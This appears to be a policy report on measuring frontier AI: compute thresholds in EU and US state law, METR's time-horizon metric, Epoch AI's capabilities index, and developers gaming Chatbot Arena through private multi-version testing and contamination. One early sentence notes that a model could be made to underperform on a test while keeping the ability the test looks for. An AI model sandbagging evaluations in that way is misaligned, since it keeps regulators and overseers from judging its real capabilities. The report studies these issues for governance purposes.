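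So neither number marks a level at which anyone had found a model to be dangerous. The same is true of the thresholds in proposed international treaties, which would ban training above them instead of asking for reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four such proposals. One would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that 10^24 is slightly below what it took to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. It also says that limiting capabilities directly would have been preferable, but computing was the proxy available.

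Cost was probably also a factor. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at favourable prices, and about $7 million for a run of 10^25. The higher threshold therefore left out universities and most start-ups. But the computing that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York now provides much of their protection.

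The states seem to have taken the threshold of 10^26 operations from the executive order, and their laws still use it although the order has been revoked. No existing model reached the threshold in 2023, but developers had trained models above it by the time California's act took effect. Without being amended, the American threshold had come to work somewhat like the European one, which covers models that already exist.

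### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the most careful case for compute thresholds, though they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

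Supporters of counting training operations favour it despite its flaws because the alternatives are worse at the start of the process. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer knows the approximate number of operations in advance, so a regulator can require precautions such as better security while training is still going on. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

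Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer could make a model do badly on a test without removing the ability the test is meant to detect, but using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that a compute threshold should decide which models get closer scrutiny, but usually not what their developers must ultimately do. They think a crude measure should trigger light duties that a developer can later be exempted from, while a precise measure can trigger more burdensome ones. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although some platforms of that size are harmless.

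By this standard California's act is well designed, because the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP only has to publish a short web page. The European duties go further, but a developer can rebut the presumption that they apply. The same unit suits the treaty proposals much less well, because no later evaluation would exempt a harmless model from a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Supporters of a ban can accept blocking harmless models only because they think that missing one dangerous model could be catastrophic.

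### When the same ability takes less computing

Sara Hooker, who in 2024 led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her judgement that the relationship between computing and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 9 × 10^23 three years later, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

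Cohere's summary of Hooker's essay gives examples of small models that beat large ones. In one, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But the number of training operations also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the 6ND formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama but took only about five times as much computing to train. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than a 22-fold difference in computing would.

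Heim and Koessler reply that such progress is gradual and isn't a way of evading the law, and that regulators can lower the threshold as it happens. They admit that this creates a dilemma, because a lower threshold brings in start-ups and academics who can now afford to reach it. The European Act doesn't resolve the dilemma. When updating the threshold, the Commission must consider both better algorithms, which make a model of a given size more capable, and "increased hardware efficiency", which only makes such a model affordable to more people.

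How well a fixed computing threshold works depends on which models a law is meant to find. A law aimed at the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, can let older abilities fall below the threshold as they come to need less computing. The leading developers also benefit from better methods and still spend the most on computing, so the newest abilities should continue to appear above the threshold. But if the aim is to find every model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, the danger stays the same while the computing needed falls, and a fixed threshold misses more such models each year. California's act combines elements of both aims. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators acknowledged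 in the preamble that models behind the frontier may pose such risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

### Reasoning training

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in an essay written jointly with members of Google DeepMind's policy team that a change in how developers use training compute is harder to correct for than better algorithms, which would be manageable on their own. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers and teaches it to work through problems at length. An operation used for reasoning training can add far more capability than one used for further pre-training.

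Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI's o1 is GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which took less than 10% as much computing as the original pre-training. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from the extra computing o1 used when it answered. OpenAI hasn't published the training figures, so the 10% could be wrong, but the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

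DeepSeek reported that reasoning training raised R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this training took a fifth as much computing as pre-training the base model, V3. That brings the total to around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the European threshold.

The European guidelines and the American state laws already count the computing used for reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training. Epoch AI reported that developers were increasing this computing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. As its share of the total grows, it pushes more models over the threshold. But the laws cannot give these operations more weight than others, and nobody knows what the weight should be, because the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how good the model was beforehand.

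Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning then added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among general models. That advice is now outdated. If California had followed it, the count in its law would leave out the most productive part of modern training.

### Computing after release

*Beyond Training* points out that none of these laws counts inference, the computing that a finished model uses when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a reply of 1,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may well give a better answer, but its training count remains 3.8 × 10^25. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold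 as powerful as one above it. Tools such as web search and programming environments also add ability without any training compute.

According to the same paper, the benefit of extra inference compute levels off unless researchers find new ways to use it, and a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, including tools and better prompting, can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26, so a tenfold margin would not be quite enough. Those estimates date from 2023, before reasoning models, and may now be too low.

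If the count included inference, the total would depend on how each customer used the model, so the law might cover a model in one company's hands and not in another's. The developer could not know before release whether the law would apply, and knowing this early was a large part of the case for counting operations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a second, lower training threshold alongside 10^26 as a possible fix. It seems more practical to leave inference out of the threshold and require developers to test their models with generous amounts of it, but that helps only with models the threshold already covers.

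### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student gains much more from each operation than it would from training on ordinary text, because the teacher has already done the learning that takes the most computing. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computing. Meta trained two of its Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth. The laws generally count the student's training but not the teacher's, so a student could gain much of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations and remain well below the threshold.

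If the teacher's training also counted, even a tiny student would be assigned the full 10^26 operations and legally become a frontier model, and a teacher can have dozens of students. The EU takes a middle course, counting the computing that produces artificial training data but not the training of the model that produced it. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing that data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

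*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats techniques of this kind as loopholes that lawmakers can close while still using the threshold to pre-select models. New York's original act closed one by adding a $5 million spending test, but the amended act has no equivalent. In Europe, the Commission can still classify a capable student model individually, but only after someone notices it.

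Epoch AI doesn't want to abolish compute thresholds either. It accepts that counting operations has practical advantages, and thinks the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing in the models that take the most computing to train. Like Heim and Koessler, it wants to use compute as a filter, followed by better tests, but it doubts that the filter will keep catching the right models. DeepSeek's V3 gives some reason for that doubt, because it was close to the state of the art with training compute at a third of the European threshold.

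### How many models a fixed threshold catches

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, projected how much computing developers would put into training each year and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. The forecast, from April 2025, gives these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
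|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The top of each interval is about three times the bottom, so the forecast is more useful for its direction than for its exact numbers. In the forecast, each year also adds more models than the year before. A regulator that could study every covered model closely in 2025 would need several times the staff by 2028 or have to examine each one less thoroughly.

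Raising the threshold occasionally would reduce the load, but the Commission's long review shows that deciding when to raise it can be slow. Kumar and Manning instead propose a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast for this rule is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, and the count doesn't climb steadily as it does with a fixed threshold.

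If the largest run to date took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, is above it. When a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25 and Llama falls below it, although it is as capable as before and anyone can still download it. This is acceptable if the law is meant to address the unknown abilities of the newest models, but it makes little sense if Llama was dangerous to begin with.

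A relative threshold is also less predictable for developers. A company planning a run would need to know what its competitors had trained, which they often keep secret, and a single very large run could suddenly exempt most other developers from their duties. A regulator could avoid these sudden changes by publishing one threshold each January, based on the largest run developers had reported by then.

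## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, proposed measuring AI models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Unlike a count of training operations, which a developer can make before the model exists, the time horizon describes what the finished model can do. An hour of work is also easier to picture than a benchmark score. The scale has no maximum, so it can in principle cover both a 2019 model that manages two-second tasks and a 2026 model that manages day-long ones.

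### Timing people, then running models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Repairing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task.

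METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

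METR then ran each model about eight times on every task, counted each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × d)), where d = log2(h ÷ t)

Here t is the task's length and h is the model's time horizon, so d is the number of times the task would have to double in length to reach the horizon. The slope b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the formula to the model's results gives the values of h and b. When t equals h, d is zero and the success rate is 50%. The formula has the same form as Elo's for chess, with the task in place of the opponent.

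Suppose a model has an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

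Some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The curve in the example gives a 98% horizon of five minutes, but METR doesn't report horizons at such high success rates because it has too little data. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

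### What the hours refer to

An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long a model can work unaided. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model might finish an 8-hour task in an hour or two. A model can also run for days without having a horizon of days. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at once.

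Trying again does not always help when a model has a 50% success rate, because it may fail some tasks every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours also depend on whose work is timed. METR's contractors had the right skills but had never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. At those ratios, a 2-hour horizon covers work that a maintainer could do in 7 to 24 minutes.

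### From one hour to 27

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, with statistical resampling giving a range of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at a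 little over six months.

| Published | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (95% interval 2.8 to 12.2) | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

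By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 12 hours or 60, and the data can hardly distinguish the two. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

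It then built harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

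Comparing models with people takes a lot of skilled work when tasks are this long. METR has typically used about four human attempts per task, and four attempts at a 27-hour task add up to nearly three weeks of work. METR had already reduced this work in Time Horizon 1.1 by measuring human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimating the others. In the November report, the models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance on those tasks is no longer a level that models have yet to reach.

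Models did worse on tasks where a computer couldn't check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and reward on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a model chose a good research direction.

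### How much error the trend can absorb

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a list of the measure's limits for METR. He had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. Horizons also varied between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

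But Kwa defended the trend, arguing that horizons had grown from seconds to hours and that a twofold error is small by comparison. ErnestScribbler tested this defence in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) by adding the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by only a little over four months.

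The defence depends on the errors being about the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those people's times would understate how long the tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true trend would be steeper. If METR's researchers overestimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed, which are mostly the long ones, the true trend would be flatter. ErnestScribbler could not test the first possibility without data that METR hasn't released.

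A more basic objection is that the tasks may be unlike most work. Adam Scholl argued in his October 2025 essay *The Length of "Horizons"* that benchmark tasks have to be self-contained and easy to score, and that AI systems are unusually good at such tasks. He also objected to the name, because "horizon" suggests a general ability to pursue ever longer goals, while the data show only that people take longer on tasks that are harder for models.

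Kwa and colleagues partly answer the objection about tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves. This suggests that METR's time horizons overstate the length of ordinary work that models can complete, but that the trend may still apply to such work. The evidence is weak for very messy work, because a computer could score even the tasks in the messier half.

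### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The two Berkeley statisticians used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their main model:

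log-odds of success = α − β × θ

θ = f(log2 t) + family effect + remainder

α is the AI's ability and θ is the task's difficulty for AIs. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β sets how strongly difficulty reduces them. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape. The last two terms allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, partly because similar tasks belong to the same family.

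The fitted curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 20-minute task was hardly harder for an AI than a 4-minute one. So an increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller improvement than a later model's increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their model by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting success on the hidden ones. It did better than the straight-line model on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AIs released around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two models gave nearly the same results. The flat stretch therefore changes the history of the trend more than it changes the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute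 that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also found that plotting each AI's ability, α, without converting it to hours gave results almost identical to METR's published horizons after rescaling. Their own improved time horizons matched METR's less well. METR's figures may therefore be good measures of ability with an imperfect conversion to hours.

The study doesn't settle the largest part of the dispute, because it assumes that METR's tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for every task. It also can't show what happens above 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. The curve could become much steeper there, or it could flatten again. If it flattens, horizons could rise from days to months with little improvement in ability.

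### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) also comes from item-response theory, but doesn't use human time. It combines models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in November 2025. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, each model gets a capability C, and a computer chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

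score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, and a model with a capability of 150 should score 73%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 160, they should score 5% and 27%.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took only the easier benchmark and a new one took only the harder, any model that took both links the old model to the new one. The index can so continue when models saturate a benchmark, as long as new benchmarks overlap with old ones.

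The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. An official can picture a task that takes five hours but not a score of 155. Scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. If Epoch AI added ten programming benchmarks, a model good at programming would probably gain on one good at chemistry.

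Some people convert ECI scores into time horizons to estimate the horizons of models that METR hasn't tested. The technology writer Ramez Naam criticized this practice in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Naam compared one such estimate for the best models of September, 26.7 hours at 80% success, with data from inside two companies. The estimate was 133 times the 80% horizon Naam calculated from OpenAI's figures, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one from Google's, about 9 minutes.

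Using the 80% horizon makes this gap look larger than the 50% horizon would. If one request in five at a company fails because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to a file, no model can have an 80% horizon above zero. The OpenAI report that Naam used also estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap between benchmark tasks and daily work is still too large to dismiss, and it fits what METR has found about contractors and messy tasks.

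### Straight line or explosion

The ECI formula and METR's formula are closely related. If C stands for the logarithm of a model's horizon and D for the logarithm of a task's length, METR's formula becomes the one Epoch AI uses. The same history can therefore look completely different depending on which number goes on the chart. Suppose that a model's horizon doubles every four months and that each doubling adds three points to a capability index:

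| Month | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 140 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 143 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 146 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 149 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 152 |
| 20 | 32 hours | 155 |

Measured in hours, progress in the last four months was 16 times as large as in the first four, and the chart curves steeply upward. The index rose three points every four months, so its chart is a straight line. Test results can't show which chart is right, because both columns predict exactly the same successes and failures.

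The disagreement is about whether the scale has equal intervals, meaning that a step of a given size represents the same amount anywhere on the scale. The Celsius scale has equal intervals in this sense, since warming a litre of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes about as much heat as warming it from 60 to 70. Finishing places in a race do not, because the winner may be a second ahead of the runner-up, who may be a minute ahead of third place. Hours have equal intervals as amounts of human labour, since 16 hours of work is twice eight, but neither hours nor index points have been shown to have equal intervals as amounts of capability. Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but equal steps on the index need not correspond to equal amounts of research effort or danger.

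This matters most for claims about speed. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this means roughly twice the progress on the ECI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Suppose a model gains 12 points in one year and 24 in the next. Its progress has doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If it represents half as much, progress has continued at the same speed.

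Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several of the four measures it examined, which included the ECI, around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. METR's time horizons have also been doubling faster. Because different scales agree, it is less likely that the way one index is scaled produced the whole effect. But the measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

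A rule with a fixed threshold avoids much of this difficulty because it depends only on how the models rank. Converting hours to index points doesn't change which models are above the threshold. OpenAI's fivefold speed test for self-improvement is more affected, because someone has to decide whether two improvements are the same size before timing them.

### Forecasts, company policies and the law

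In March 2025, the month it published the horizon paper, METR submitted its evidence to the US government in response to the White House's request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The chart then spread much further than most technical results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

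This measure has been used mainly for forecasting. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Using a simple extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues had expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

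Individual forecasts have been hard to judge because the measurements keep changing. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but METR had changed the tasks by then.

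The November forecasts relied more on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A forecast that can influence governments thus depends partly on whether points on the ECI are equal in size.

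Task length entered company policy before METR published its chart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The checkpoint was an early warning that a model was approaching the policy's threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

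The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's framework would go further and require OpenAI to halt once a model can do two months of skilled work. At METR's November doubling time, models would reach that length around the end of 2027. But nobody has a set of tasks that long, and METR points out that projects lasting months usually involve working with other people, which its tasks don't. A model might do well on a two-month task with weekly advice from a manager and fail without it, and METR has no rule for which result counts.

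No law appears to impose a duty based on a model's time horizon. The EU AI Act comes closest. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether to classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, and a long time horizon could serve as evidence of that autonomy.

The measurements would currently be difficult to use as a legal threshold. With a threshold of three hours, METR's January 2026 revision would have moved GPT-5 from below the line to above it five months after release. A threshold of eight hours would have left it unclear whether Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 had crossed, given the uncertainty in both models' figures. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published figures. Developers could contest such changes in court.

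A law would also need someone to make the measurements. METR, which has limited staff, usually needs at least one or two weeks after it gets access to a model, and it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 months after release. A developer couldn't know before training whether the law would apply. But a horizon reflects what reasoning training, distillation and extra inference add to a model, much of which a count of training operations doesn't capture. A horizon is therefore more useful after training, when a regulator has to decide which models above a compute threshold need closer study.

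## How developers and models respond to being scored, 2024 to 2026

An AI model's score depends on which version the developer enters, what data that version was trained on and what it does during the test. The score is therefore less stable than the bore of a cylinder, which is the same each time an inspector measures it. Since 2024 researchers have documented all three effects on published scores. The effects resemble what law schools did to improve their rank, and almost all the documented cases arose where no legal duty depended on the score.

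### Entering the best of many versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale much like chess's Elo system, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups. By 2025 AI companies and journalists treated the site's ranking as the standard comparison of chatbots.

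Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, which involved 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled contests on the live site in early 2025 to find unreleased models that developers were testing under code names. Meta was testing 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, Google was testing 10 and the start-up Reka was testing one. Meta was testing 16 more in a separate ranking for questions about images. A developer could compare all its versions privately, and the site published a score only for the one the developer released.

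This gives an advantage even if every version is equally good. Each rating contains random error because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest-rated version is likely to be one whose error raised its rating. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 equally good versions will on average score 1.5σ too high, and the highest of 27 about 2σ too high. Ratings in the study's own trials had margins of roughly 20 points either way, which makes σ about 10, so a developer who entered 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points.

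Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

How much a developer can gain overall is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from testing 10 versions but about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on the assumed variation between versions. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people voted on the released model. LMArena also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between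 their scores was noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose the highest of several noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

The two sides are partly describing different situations. If the versions' scores differ only by luck, new votes will remove the advantage of picking the top scorer, as LMArena says. If the versions really differ, the developer learns which one the site's visitors prefer, and the gain lasts. LMArena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to this audience much more closely than a company with one. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address developers publishing only their best score.

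Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and one of its senior authors was Sara Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. But it agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

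The Llama 4 episode shows a larger effect than luck could produce. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered LMArena's leaderboard in second place, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

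If a law imposed duties on every model above a certain rating, developers would instead want to submit the version with the lowest score. Noise alone could also determine which models the law covered. With a threshold of 1,060, one of the two identical copies of Aya Vision would have been covered and the other exempt. Such a law would have to require that the tested version be the one customers will use, and it would need to limit repeated attempts. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every result, and suggest letting each developer test at most three versions at a time.

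### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because many benchmarks are online and developers train on much of the internet. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without having its questions, for example by training on similar ones or by keeping whichever training method gives the best score.

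Entering many models in Chatbot Arena also helps developers with tuning, because they receive the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. They then trained several copies of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from the Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the Arena's style. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% but did little better on other tests, so its ArenaHard score rose much faster than its general ability. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena itself.

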